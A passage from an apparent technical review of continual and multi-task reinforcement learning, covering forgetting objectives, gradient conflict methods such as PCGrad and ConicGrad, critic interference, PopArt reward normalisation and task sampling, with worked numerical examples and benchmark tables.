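Here π_i is the policy saved after task i, so each bracket is the forgetting on that task, and λ is the weight on forgetting. The saved scores J_i(π_i) do not depend on the current policy, and dropping them leaves J_k(π) + λ × Σ J_i(π), a weighted sum of returns. With λ = 1, this sum is k times the average return over all tasks so far, so penalising forgetting in this way is equivalent to maximising that average.

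The paper calls the average return across tasks an "oracle" objective because the agent would need access to its old tasks to compute it. J₁(π) is the return of the current policy on task 1, and it changes with every update. The robot could record its old drawer score of 0.9 and use it in the average, but that score is a constant, so its gradient is zero. The update would then be (1/k)∇J_k, which differs from ∇J_k only in length. To change the direction of the update, the robot would need drawers, recordings of drawers or a simulator of them.

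If the agent does have access to earlier tasks, each task's weight still shrinks as the sequence grows. Under a plain average, the drawer task has a weight of 1 when the robot learns it, 1/2 at the next stage, 1/10 at the tenth and 1/50 at the fiftieth. Practice on each task shrinks at the same rate. With a budget of 10,000 episodes per stage, each task gets 5,000 episodes when there are two tasks and 200 when there are fifty, so the estimates for every old task become noisier as its weight shrinks. At the fiftieth stage, the newest task also gets only a fiftieth of the weight and the practice, which slows its learning. A designer can give the new task a larger share, but only by taking it from the old ones.

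### When the agent's behaviour chooses its data

In reinforcement learning, the training data depends on the agent's own behaviour as well as on the task schedule. An image classifier that mislabels a cat still gets the next picture in the set, but an agent that walks into a pit on the first level of a game gets no data from the second. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) describe the data stream as partly endogenous, since the current policy determines which states and outcomes the agent meets. A skill can therefore drop out of training even if the task never changes.

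Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied this in agents that start with useful skills and then train on one larger task. They divide the states of that task into CLOSE, which the agent reaches easily from the start, and FAR, which it can reach only by getting through CLOSE. Let ρ be the probability that the agent reaches FAR, V its expected return from there on, and C the return it collects before that. Ignoring discounting, its return on the whole task is

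J = C + ρ × V.

If V falls by 0.5, J falls by 0.5ρ. If the agent gets through once in a hundred episodes, J falls by 0.005, and the loss shows up only in those episodes. If it never gets through, the FAR skill has an effective weight of zero, just as if it belonged to a finished task. By the time the agent has mastered CLOSE and needs the FAR skill, updates made for CLOSE may have destroyed it.

An appendix to the paper reduces the problem to two states and one parameter θ. In state 0, the agent moves to state 1 with probability θ and otherwise stays. In state 1, it stays with probability |2θ − 1| and otherwise falls back to state 0. The reward is 1 for moving to state 1 or staying there, 0 for staying in state 0, and −1 for falling back, with γ = 0.9. Pretraining in state 1 alone has left the agent at θ = 0, where it always stays in state 1 but never leaves state 0. The best setting is θ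 = 1, where it always leaves state 0 and always stays in state 1, for a return of 10. But raising θ from 0 makes the agent better at leaving state 0 and worse at staying in state 1. Gradient ascent stops at θ = 0.11, where the return is 2.22 and the agent stays in state 1 only 78 per cent of the time. If each state had its own parameter, this obstacle would disappear.

The main experiments used three much larger environments. One was NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The pretrained agent had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, from 115 billion recorded steps, and it scored about 5,200 points. It copied the program imperfectly and rarely got beyond the first level, so the deeper levels were the FAR states. After further training with reinforcement learning, each agent played 1,000 test games.

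| Training | Score | Dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Pretrained, then plain training | 647 | 1.02 |
| With a penalty on changes to important weights | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| With a KL penalty on AutoAscend's games | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| With a KL penalty on the agent's own games | 10,588 | 2.66 |

With plain training, the agent lost nearly nine-tenths of its initial score and ended slightly below an agent that had never been pretrained. The return that training was meant to raise also fell, so gains elsewhere did not offset the lost skill. When a penalty kept the agent near its pretrained behaviour on the states it visited, it reached twice its initial score from the same starting point.

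In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards, an agent first trained on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards and then played from Room 1. Its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably while it trained on the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 again, but never returned to its pretrained level. Agents trained with a KL penalty on stored Room 7 play, or with a penalty on weight changes, kept a stable success rate throughout.

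The robot-arm test, built from Meta-World tasks, required the arm to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a plug and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The arm had already learned the last two jobs to 100 per cent success. After 100,000 steps of plain training on the full sequence, its success rate on the wall job was zero, and over the whole run it did no better than an arm trained from scratch. With a KL penalty on stored states, the arm completed all four jobs in 80 per cent of episodes. The network had a separate output head for each job, so the forgetting must have come from changes to the layers they shared.

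Two further tests support the explanation that the skills decayed because the arm was not using them. Wołczyk and colleagues varied how many new jobs came before the two known ones and measured forward transfer on the known jobs. Under plain training, transfer on the wall job fell from 0.18 when one new job came first to zero when four did, while the KL penalty kept it between 0.93 and 0.98. The uncertainty for plain training was wide, but the difference between the methods was clear. When the known jobs came first, so that the arm practised them from the first episode, the forgetting disappeared, and plain training did as well as the protected methods or slightly better.

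The best place to measure the KL differed between environments. In NetHack, the penalty on the agent's own games gave the highest score, even though those games contained few deep levels early in training. The agent began close to the program it had copied, and the researchers suggest that protecting the states it visited may have been enough. But early games never reached Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon, so this penalty preserved that skill less well than the penalty on AutoAscend's games, which included the puzzle from the start. In the other two environments, the penalty on the agent's own states failed completely, because it held the agent to the pretrained policy in CLOSE states that the policy had never learned to handle. This agrees with the bound, which requires the KL to be measured in situations where the old skill applies.

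The study covers two ways a skill can drop out of the data. Its largest network had about 33 million weights, which is tiny compared with current language models. The researchers also point out that retention methods can do harm, since a penalty that ties an agent to a poor policy keeps it performing badly.

### If the old tasks never come back

The robot in the drawer example may never see a drawer again, so it is hard to say what it has lost. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this point to argue against the usual measures of forgetting. They propose that an agent should maximise its average reward per step over an unending lifetime, within a limit on computation. By that standard, performance on a task that never reappears is irrelevant, and forgetting it is not "catastrophic". An agent with limited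 computation cannot keep everything, so it does better to drop what it will not need and use the capacity for something else.

Even a task that returns may not be worth remembering. A software engineer who has forgotten a programming language can relearn it at the start of a year-long project and still do the project well. The paper's main example is an agent that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons. A large network learns both seasonal patterns and can then stop learning, but a network too small to hold both does best by relearning each pattern when its season arrives.

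Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, go further by defining the field as problems in which the best agents never stop learning. In their experiment, an agent moved through a grid that switched at random among ten versions, on average every 1,000 steps, with no signal of which version was active. An agent with a constant learning rate, which kept overwriting what it had learned, earned more than one whose learning rate shrank to zero. This shows that settling on one policy is a mistake in a changing world, but not that overwriting is the best response. Each agent had a single table of values. An agent with ten tables and a way of recognising the active version could have skipped much of the relearning, and it would also never stop learning by the paper's definition, because it would keep switching between policies. Abel and colleagues acknowledge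 that their definition depends on which set of policies the agent searches. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of agents that keep learning after deployment, adds that changing the learning rule can also affect whether a learner counts as continual.

Meinert and colleagues make a more useful distinction, between stability and immutability. An agent in a changing world has to change, so overwritten weights or altered predictions are not failures in themselves. A drop in an old score is a failure of stability only if new learning has damaged an ability that still applies or may be needed again. If the agent deliberately discards something of little value to stay within its memory budget, they treat that as capacity management. They also exclude cases where the ability is intact but the agent cannot tell that it applies, as when two mazes look alike but have different goals. On this view,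 interpreting a table of scores on old tasks requires judging which tasks still matter, which cannot be determined from the scores alone.

Whether a lifetime objective rewards remembering depends on how often a task comes back and how long it takes to relearn. Suppose a task comes back every N steps, a competent agent earns 1 per step on it, and an agent that has forgotten it needs T steps to climb steadily from 0 back to 1. The forgetful agent then loses about T/2 in reward each time the task comes back, or T/(2N) per step of its lifetime. With T = 2,000 and N = 10,000, the loss is 0.1 per step. If remembering lowers the agent's reward on everything else by 0.02 per step, it is worth it. If the task comes back only every 100,000 steps, the loss from forgetting falls to 0.01 per step, and the agent does better to forget. Fast relearning also reduces this loss, which is why the software engineer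 can forget without losing much.

Over an unending lifetime, no finite number of events affects average reward, so this objective gives no value to a skill that the agent will need only once, however much depends on it. Kumar and colleagues admit that their measure cannot distinguish between two agents if the only difference is that one wastes its first 10,000 steps. They mention adding another criterion, but suspect that limits on the agent's capacity may make it unnecessary. For a robot that has to shut a gas valve in an emergency, a minimum level of performance on that task is a better requirement than a long-run average.

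Their argument is a good reason to be selective about which old skills to protect, but sequential training is not selective. The objective of stage k gives zero weight to old tasks whether or not they will come up again, and the same updates can damage both kinds. An agent that maximised lifetime reward would have to estimate how each update affects future return on an old task, which again takes data from that task. Skills can be lost even when the return rewards keeping them. Every full episode for the robot arm ended with the two jobs it already knew, so the return rewarded remembering them from the first step of training, but the arm lost both before it had learned to reach that part of the episode.

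## How learning one task changes a shared network's performance on another

Block practice can ruin the robot's drawer skill because both skills depend on some of the same weights. A step of size α along the gradient of task j changes the return on task i by about α times the dot product of the two gradients,

α × ∇J_i · ∇J_j.

A positive dot product means that practice on task j also improves performance on task i, and a negative one means that it harms it. The formula is symmetric, so if a block step harms the drawer skill, a drawer step taken at the same moment would harm the block skill equally. The dot product is a sum with one term per weight. The terms for the drawer's own output head are zero because the block return doesn't depend on those weights, so all the transfer comes through shared weights.

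This is a first-order approximation, accurate only while the weights stay close to their starting values. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, used the same kind of approximation to predict how likely a policy network was to choose each action after further training. The error was about 2 per cent or less when the weights had moved by up to 1 per cent, and as much as 10 per cent when they had moved by about 5 per cent. The dot product therefore describes single updates well, but it becomes less accurate over a long training stage because the gradients change.

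### Two gradients that pull apart

Suppose a network has two weights and the gradients of the two tasks' returns are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Joint training on the average return moves the weights along the mean gradient, (−0.5, 0.5). For a small step size α, the return on task 1 changes by about αg₁ · (−0.5, 0.5) = −0.5α, and the return on task 2 by about αg₂ · (−0.5, 0.5) = 1.5α. The average return rises by about 0.5α, but task 1 gets worse.

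Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when their dot product is negative. (Two tasks can have conflicting gradients at some point in training and still be fully compatible.) Their method, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other and leaves gradients that don't conflict alone. Here the dot product is −2, so PCGrad alters both gradients:

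g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂ = (1, 0) + (2/5)(−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂ · g₁ / |g₁|²) g₁ = (−2, 1) + 2(1, 0) = (0, 1).

The first result is perpendicular to g₂ and the second is perpendicular to g₁. A step of size α along their mean, (0.1, 0.7), raises task 1's return by 0.1α and task 2's by 0.5α.

With two tasks, PCGrad never lowers either return to first order. With more tasks, it projects each gradient against the others one at a time, in random order, and a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks. It proposes CAGrad, which looks for the update that most improves the worst-off task within a set distance of the average gradient. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates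 and How to Find Them In a Cone* (Hassanpour, Janjua and colleagues, 2025) replaces the distance with an angle, so its method, ConicGrad, can choose any update inside a cone around the average gradient.

The table compares three updates for the example, all of the same length, about 0.71. The last row shows the best update inside a 60-degree cone. The gains are in units of α.

| Update | Direction | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
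|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| PCGrad | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Best update in the cone | (0.18, 0.68) | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Following the gradient of the plain average gives the largest average gain, because no other step of the same length raises J̄ faster. The other two methods have a smaller average gain but keep task 1's return from falling.

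### When a conflict does lasting damage

Gradient conflict at one step does not necessarily lower either task's final return. Call the two weights x and y, and let the returns be J₁ = −½x² and J₂ = −½(y − 2x)². Both reach their maximum of 0 at x = 0, y = 0, so the tasks are compatible. At (−1, −3), both returns are −0.5 and the gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1), as in the example. If training follows the plain average gradient with α = 0.1, the conflict lowers task 1's return to −0.63 by the sixth step. The return is back at −0.5 by the twenty-second step and then approaches 0 over several hundred steps. Task 2's return also approaches 0.

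Yu and colleagues also argue that conflict between gradients isn't harmful on its own, because the average gradient is still the right direction for improving average performance. They expect trouble when conflict coincides with two other conditions, a combination they call the "tragic triad".

One condition is a large difference in gradient size. If g₂ were ten times as long, the average gradient would be (−9.5, 5), and task 1 would lose 9.5α per step instead of 0.5α. With PCGrad, task 1 would still gain 0.1α, because the projection of g₁ depends only on the direction of g₂.

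The other condition is high curvature, meaning that the gradients change quickly as the weights move. The first-order estimate then overstates the gain on the dominant task and understates the loss on the other. In the example, the first-order estimate is that a step along the average gradient with α = 0.1 raises the average return by 0.05. If the average return curves downwards along that direction with a second derivative of −30, the curvature subtracts 0.075 and the average return falls by 0.025. Training can then stall at a point where both tasks could still improve.

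To test this, Yu and colleagues followed the first 100 training iterations on two Meta-World tasks, reaching for a target and pressing a button. The loss had positive curvature, which is equivalent to negative curvature in the return, and this curvature rose throughout. Before the agent had learned the second task, conflicting gradients usually differed enough in size to meet one condition of the paper's theorem about when PCGrad does better. This became less common once the PCGrad agent began to learn the task. These results fit the explanation, but they come from one pair of tasks over a short stretch of training.

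If two tasks reward opposite behaviour, no update direction can improve both. In the left-or-right example, where the agent goes left with probability p, the gradients with respect to p are 1 and −1.1. Because they have opposite signs, PCGrad reduces both to zero and p does not change. An agent that has mastered going left keeps that skill but never learns to go right, whereas maximising the plain average would drive p to 0.

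Gradients from different tasks may also barely overlap. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a language model separately on mathematics, science, logic and programming, and compared the directions in which the weights moved. The cosine between any two directions was about 0.00001 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.1 or more after training on worked solutions. They attribute this partly to GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, which has the model write several answers to each prompt and scores each against the group's average. The scores sum to zero, so any push on the weights that all the answers share cancels out. However, a near-zero cosine between two total weight changes doesn't prove that neither task harmed the other, because the harm depends on the slope of the old task's return along the new change.

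### Interference in the value network

Many robot-learning algorithms train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. The actor learns to favour actions with high estimates. If several tasks share a critic, training on one task can distort the critic's estimates for another.

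Suppose the critic correctly rates pulling the drawer handle at 0.9 and pushing it at 0.1, and training on the block task then shifts these estimates to 0.4 and 0.5. In the next drawer episode, the actor's gradient favours pushing, even if block training did not change the actor's drawer behaviour. Projecting the block gradient away from this drawer gradient would protect the wrong action. The error also spreads to the estimates for earlier states, because the critic learns each estimate partly from its own estimate for the next state.

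For this reason, Yu and colleagues apply PCGrad to the critic's gradients as well as the actor's. Another remedy is to give each task's reward its own critic. *SLIM* (2024), a paper on robot manipulation, describes earlier work on games in which this reduced interference between the reward signals and made learning more stable. The same problem can arise within a single task if its reward has several terms. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) treats those terms like separate tasks and extends PCGrad so that the robot's main goals take priority over terms that only smooth its behaviour.

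In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on eight Atari games at once, using a single network to predict values, actions, rewards and the next state of the game. The agent learned Pong quickly and kept playing it well, but its score on Seaquest rose and then collapsed, even though training on Seaquest continued. At the same time, many more of the network's units became inactive, a sign of lost plasticity. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to gradients from the easy games overwhelming those from the hard ones. Of the five kinds of change they tried, sending inputs through different specialised sub-networks, so that the games shared fewer weights, helped most. Changing how the optimiser combined the tasks gave small or inconsistent gains.

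### Do gradient methods beat a plain sum?

The usual test in reinforcement learning is MT10, the ten-task version of Meta-World. Hassanpour and colleagues report these average success rates over ten runs, with standard errors. Nash-MTL, another optimiser in the table, treats the choice of update as a bargaining problem between the tasks.

| Method | Average success on MT10 |
|---|---|
| One agent, plain sum of losses | 0.49 ± 0.07 |
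| PCGrad | 0.72 ± 0.02 |
| CAGrad | 0.83 ± 0.05 |
| Nash-MTL, as first published | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| Nash-MTL, in a later reproduction | 0.80 ± 0.13 |
| ConicGrad | 0.89 ± 0.02 |
| Ten separate agents | 0.90 ± 0.03 |

One shared agent trained with ConicGrad performs nearly as well as ten separate agents. But results for the older methods vary a lot between papers. Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad solved all ten tasks, while it scores 72 per cent in this table. Results for the plain sum vary widely too. Zhang and colleagues got 71.3 per cent with it on the same benchmark, which differs from this table's figure by 22 points, more than the gap between PCGrad and ConicGrad.

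Kurin and colleagues found no special optimiser significantly better than a well-tuned plain sum on Meta-World. Their criticism was based partly on an unstable baseline, and they suggest that the plain sum's weaker results in earlier work came from a lack of reward normalisation. They also suggest that special optimisers had looked better because many of them work as regularisers, techniques that reduce overfitting.

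Part of the argument is that PCGrad's update is always a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights that change from step to step. In the two-weight example, (0.1, 0.7) equals 1.5g₁ + 0.7g₂, so PCGrad has only changed the weights from 0.5 each to 1.5 and 0.7. With more than two tasks, PCGrad projects the gradients in random order, which makes the weights random too, and such randomness often reduces overfitting. Several of these optimisers can also stop where training on the plain sum would continue, as PCGrad does when two gradients are exactly opposed. Stopping early is another common way to limit overfitting.

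The experimental evidence comes from CelebA, a set of 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces. When Kurin and colleagues removed the standard regularisation, the plain sum overfitted sooner than the special optimisers, but it matched them when its training was stopped early. Training with PCGrad took roughly 35 times as long as with the plain sum. This evidence is about image classification, and overfitting is less obviously a problem for an agent tested on the same ten tasks it trains on. Kurin and colleagues call their explanation partial and accept that the plain sum may do worse in some settings. They also left out some newer optimisers, including Nash-MTL, so their results don't show whether ConicGrad would keep its advantage over a better baseline.

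Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, reply with supervised learning experiments in which they tuned every method. They first used images of two overlapping handwritten digits. When the network had to classify one digit and redraw the other, most of the special optimisers beat the plain sum. When it had to do the same thing to both digits, nearly all of them settled on almost equal weights and did about as well as the plain sum. This held even when the network redrew both digits, where interference was strong enough to make it about 20 per cent worse than separate networks. The gradients were of similar size, so the special optimisers had little imbalance to correct. This fits the argument of Yu and colleagues that conflict does most harm when one gradient dominates.

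Gama and Grassi then made a street-scene problem harder in steps. The special optimiser they tested helped only after they added a third task, and helped much more after they raised the number of object classes from 7 to 19. Switching to a smaller network made little difference. Their results suggest that the plain sum works well for a few similar tasks but less well as the tasks become more numerous and less alike, though none of the experiments involved reinforcement learning.

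Another option is a sum with fixed but unequal weights, which Gama and Grassi found competitive with the special optimisers. *AutoScale* (2025) also reports that weighted sums match or beat more complex methods in many large experiments, and that the main difficulty is finding good weights without too much computation. Searching every combination quickly becomes impractical as tasks are added, so the paper proposes a way to find good weights within a single training run. On current evidence, gradient methods are best seen as automatic ways of choosing the weights. They are useful where gradients differ greatly in size, but a tuned sum is the better choice where it does the same job in a fraction of the time.

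### Grouping tasks that help one another

A designer can avoid putting badly matched tasks in the same network instead of repairing conflicts at every step. Training a network on every possible group to see which ones work would take too long, since even ten tasks have more than 1,000 subsets.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the results instead. They first train one policy on all the tasks, then use the first-order approximation to predict how well it would do after further training on each of many random subsets of the tasks. For each pair of tasks, they average the predicted scores of the subsets that contain both. Their algorithm then sorts the tasks into groups with high scores, and they train a separate policy on each group. The procedure needs up to 26 times less computation than finding the groups by full training.

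On MT10, three groups chosen in this way reached an average success rate of 94.0 per cent. Three random groups reached 58.2 per cent, worse than one policy for all ten tasks, so using three networks doesn't explain the gain. Each group's policy also used an architecture that routes tasks through different modules, and that architecture reached 82.0 per cent with one policy for all ten tasks. The chosen groups beat ordinary joint training by 23 points, but the fairest estimate of what grouping itself added is 12 points.

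Zhang and colleagues also grouped tasks by the similarity of their gradients, which gave only 69.6 per cent. The dot product is accurate for the next update, but it seems to predict poorly which tasks will help one another over a whole training run.

### Does a more different task cause more forgetting?

Grouping works on tasks that are all available at once. In sequential training, it would help to predict how much a new task will damage an old one. The gradients of two tasks agree when the tasks use the same features in the same way, and their dot product is close to zero when the tasks use entirely different features. The damage should therefore be worst at intermediate similarity, where the tasks use the same features for different purposes, rather than between the most different tasks. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Graham, 2023) cites two supervised learning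 studies that found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity.

Graham's own study, a master's thesis that appeared online in August 2026, tested the question in reinforcement learning. The agent had to cross a network of paths to a fixed goal in as few steps as possible. It practised on one network for 2,500 episodes, then on an altered version for another 2,500, and Graham then tested it on the original. Graham used ten degrees of alteration and three sizes of network, with 100 trials of each size, which gave a wide range of differences between the old and new tasks. Graham measured these differences by combining two geometric distances between the networks, and measured forgetting by the change in the number of steps the agent needed on the original.

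Graham found no statistically significant effect of task similarity on its own, and forgetting varied widely between trials, sometimes by thousands of steps. In the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar tasks, fell by about half as tasks became less similar, and rose again for the most different, which is nearly the reverse of the supervised result. In the largest size, similarity made no visible difference.

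The design limits what one can conclude from this. The agent stored its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each move from each place, so one task could affect the other only through entries that both used, not through a shared network. Graham took the absolute value of the change in steps, so an agent that got faster counted as having forgotten. The test was also noisy because the agent chose moves at random, with a preference for those with higher estimates. If the agent were 20 steps from the goal, even perfect estimates would make a step forward only about 1.3 times as likely as a step back. The question remains open for agents with neural networks.

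### Without the old task, there is no gradient to protect

PCGrad can protect the drawer skill only if it can compute the drawer gradient at the current weights, which is impossible during block training. The robot can't use a saved drawer gradient instead, because that gradient was computed at earlier weights.

The two returns J₁ = −½x² and J₂ = −½(y − 2x)² show why. If training starts again at (−1, −3) but continues on task 1 alone until it is perfect, the weights move to (0, −3), where the gradient of J₁ is zero. The first-order formula therefore predicts that a small step for task 2 will not lower J₁. But a step with α = 0.1 moves x to −0.6 and lowers J₁ by 0.18, entirely because of curvature. The gradients conflict only after this step, and a task 1 gradient saved at the end of the first stage would still be zero.

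If training on task 2 continues until performance on it is perfect, the weights end at (−1.2, −2.4). Task 1 then has a return of −0.72, worse than the −0.5 it had before any training. Joint training from the same starting point brings both returns to 0. The two cases differ only in access to task 1.

The other remedies also need access to all the tasks. ConicGrad compares the gradients of all tasks at every step. The algorithm in *Theoretical Study of Conflict-Avoidant Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) evaluates the current policy on every task and draws new samples from each before updating the actor. Zhang and colleagues begin by training one policy on all the tasks they want to group. Yu and colleagues distinguish PCGrad from sequential learning methods that also project gradients but have to keep information about past tasks, for instance by storing gradients.

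## How reward scale and task sampling decide which skills survive

Tasks rarely count equally, even when all of them are available throughout training. The size of a task's rewards and its share of training both affect how much it counts towards the average return, and designers often set these weights without meaning to.

Suppose the maximum return is 1,000 on task A and 10 on task B. If an agent's return rises by 20 on A and falls from 10 to 0 on B, its average return rises by 5. If each return is first divided by its task's maximum, the same change is a gain of 0.02 on A and a loss of 1 on B, so the average falls by 0.49. Any average lets gains on one task offset losses on another, but with unscaled returns, how much gain is needed depends on the units chosen for each task's rewards.

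### Why large rewards dominate the updates

In an actor-critic algorithm, the agent compares the return G that followed an action with the critic's estimate v, then makes the action more or less likely in proportion to G − v. If returns on task A are 100 times as large as those on task B, this difference is usually about 100 times as large on A, and so are A's updates to the shared weights.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, say that the size of an update depends on the scale of the rewards, how often they arrive and how competent the agent already is. The imbalance between tasks can grow during training, because an agent that improves at one task collects more reward there, which makes that task's updates larger still. Since the agent's competence keeps changing, nobody can work out the right scale for each task in advance.

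A common remedy is to clip every reward to between −1 and 1. This changes the objective, since a 500-point bonus then counts the same as a 10-point one, and the agent learns to collect rewards often instead of collecting large ones. It also solves only part of the problem, because a game that gives a point every second still produces much larger returns than a game that gives one point at the end.

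### PopArt, step by step

PopArt rescales each task's returns while the agent trains. For every task it keeps a running mean μ and a running mean square ν of the returns. After each new return G, it updates them:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βG

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βG²

with β = 0.0003, and the spread of the returns is σ = √(ν − μ²). The critic has one output per task, n, which estimates the return on the rescaled units. Its estimate in the original units is v = σn + μ. Both the actor and the critic then learn from the normalised error

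(G − μ)/σ − n.

Substituting n = (v − μ)/σ into this gives (G − v)/σ, so the actor's update is the usual one divided by σ, the spread of the task's returns.

Whenever μ and σ change, the same n would suddenly stand for a different return, and the critic's estimates would all shift. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer of the critic. If n = wf + b, where f is the output of the layer below, the new values are

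w′ = σw/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.

For example, if σ = 10, μ = 50, wf = 0.3 and b = 0.2, then n = 0.5 and v = 55. If the statistics change to σ′ = 20 and μ′ = 60, then w′f = 0.15, b′ = −0.4 and n = −0.25. The estimate is still 20 × (−0.25) + 60 = 55.

Hessel and colleagues trained one network on 57 Atari games with IMPALA, an agent that collects experience from many copies of its environments in parallel, and then added PopArt. The table gives the median score across the games, where random play scores 0 per cent and a human player scores 100 per cent.

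| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

With the original rewards, the unnormalised agent learned nothing on at least half of the games. PopArt's running mean rose above 2,500 on Crazy Climber but never passed 15 on Bowling, so the raw updates would have been very unequal. A control agent with a separate critic output for each game but no normalisation did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the extra outputs do not explain PopArt's gain.

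A high median doesn't rule out failure on individual games, though, since 28 of the 57 can score anything below it. On 30 three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, the researchers instead capped each score at 100 per cent before averaging, so that superhuman play on one task could not make up for failure on another. PopArt raised this average from 60.6 to 73.5 per cent.

Normalisation replaces accidental weights with weights of 1/σ, which are still a choice. If task A's rewards were a hundred times larger than B's because A really was that much more important, PopArt would remove that difference from the updates.

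### Normalising advantages one task at a time

Many algorithms already normalise. PPO, for example, usually subtracts the mean of the advantages in a batch and divides by their standard deviation. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* that normalising over all the tasks at once favours those with larger returns.

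Suppose the critic still underestimates returns on task A, so that a bad action there has an estimated advantage of 80 and a good one 120. On task B, the bad action has an estimated advantage of −1 and the good one +1. The four estimates have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 52.

| | A, bad action | A, good action | B, bad action | B, good action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw advantage | 80 | 120 | −1 | 1 |
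| Normalised over both tasks | 0.58 | 1.35 | −0.98 | −0.94 |
| Normalised within each task | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Normalising over both tasks together makes the update lower the probability of the good action on B. If the agent tries the bad action equally often, the two downward pushes nearly cancel, but the remaining difference between good and bad is only 0.04, compared with 2 when each task has its own mean and standard deviation. In a small batch, the agent may have tried only the good action, so there is no second push to cancel the first. Corrado and colleagues found that normalising within each task made learning more data-efficient on MT10, the ten-task Meta-World benchmark, and used it for every method they compared.

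### The same robot tasks with new rewards

Meta-World's maintainers replaced its original reward functions (V1) with new ones (V2) without documenting the change, and researchers went on comparing results across the two versions. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) ran the same algorithms on both. In the pick-and-place task, the reward per step peaks at around 1,200 under V1 and at 10 under V2. V2 also keeps returns in a similar range across all 50 tasks.

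The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for three network designs that share some weights between tasks and separate others.

| Network | MT10, V1 | MT10, V2 | MT50, V1 | MT50, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

PaCo's success on MT10 nearly tripled, although the robot, the tasks and the definition of success stayed the same. An earlier publication had put MOORE at 88.7 per cent and Soft Modularization at 71.8, but the Soft Modularization figure matches its V1 result, while MOORE's came from V2. When both trained on V2, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead. McLean and colleagues also could not reproduce PCGrad's published success, probably because it came from a version of the benchmark that no longer exists. Differences between benchmark versions may also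 explain some of the disagreement between papers about gradient methods.

V2 also changed how the rewards guide the arm towards its goal, so scale may not account for the whole improvement. But the critic's error was much lower under V2, as one would expect if the critic fitted returns of very different sizes poorly. For comparison, MAML and RL², two algorithms that learn to adapt to new tasks, fit a new linear baseline to each batch instead of training a critic network. MAML did equally well under both sets of rewards, while RL² did much worse under V1, possibly because its network takes the raw rewards as an input.

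In *ARS*, Cho, Park and colleagues rescale each task's rewards based on that task's history and periodically reset parts of the network. They report large gains on Meta-World's harder tasks.

### Practice time is also a weight

If each training episode comes from task i with probability q_i, the average update follows the gradient of

q₁J₁(π) + … + q_kJ_k(π).

A task that gets twice as many episodes as another has twice the weight in the average return, even if the code sets no explicit weights. If the tasks' rewards also differ in scale, the two effects multiply.

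Sampling tasks in proportion to their weights gives the same average update as sampling them equally and multiplying their gradients by the weights, but the noise differs. Suppose four tasks have weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and the gradient from a single episode has variance 1 on every task. Drawing N episodes in proportion to the weights gives the combined gradient a variance of 1/N. Drawing N/4 episodes from each task and multiplying by the weights gives 4 × (0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.7²)/N, or about 2.1/N. The variance is higher because the task with weight 0.7 gets only a quarter of the episodes, and its noise is multiplied by the largest weight.

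Corrado and colleagues measured how a task's difficulty affects the amount of data it needs, using four small grid mazes with increasingly distant goals. To estimate each maze's gradient with the same accuracy, the agent needed episodes in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4. That gives the easiest maze 12 per cent of the data and the hardest 47 per cent, compared with 25 per cent each under an equal split. When they sampled the mazes equally and put larger weights on the hard ones, the agent learned more slowly than with no weighting, partly because it learned the easy mazes later and had less to transfer from them.

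Equal practice can therefore waste many training steps. Suppose an agent must learn ten unrelated tasks, nine of which take 1 million steps each and one of which takes 11 million. It needs 20 million steps in total, but if it divides its time equally, it takes 110 million to learn them all. If training stops at 50 million, the average return will be high even though the agent hasn't learned the slowest task.

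### How early progress takes over the data

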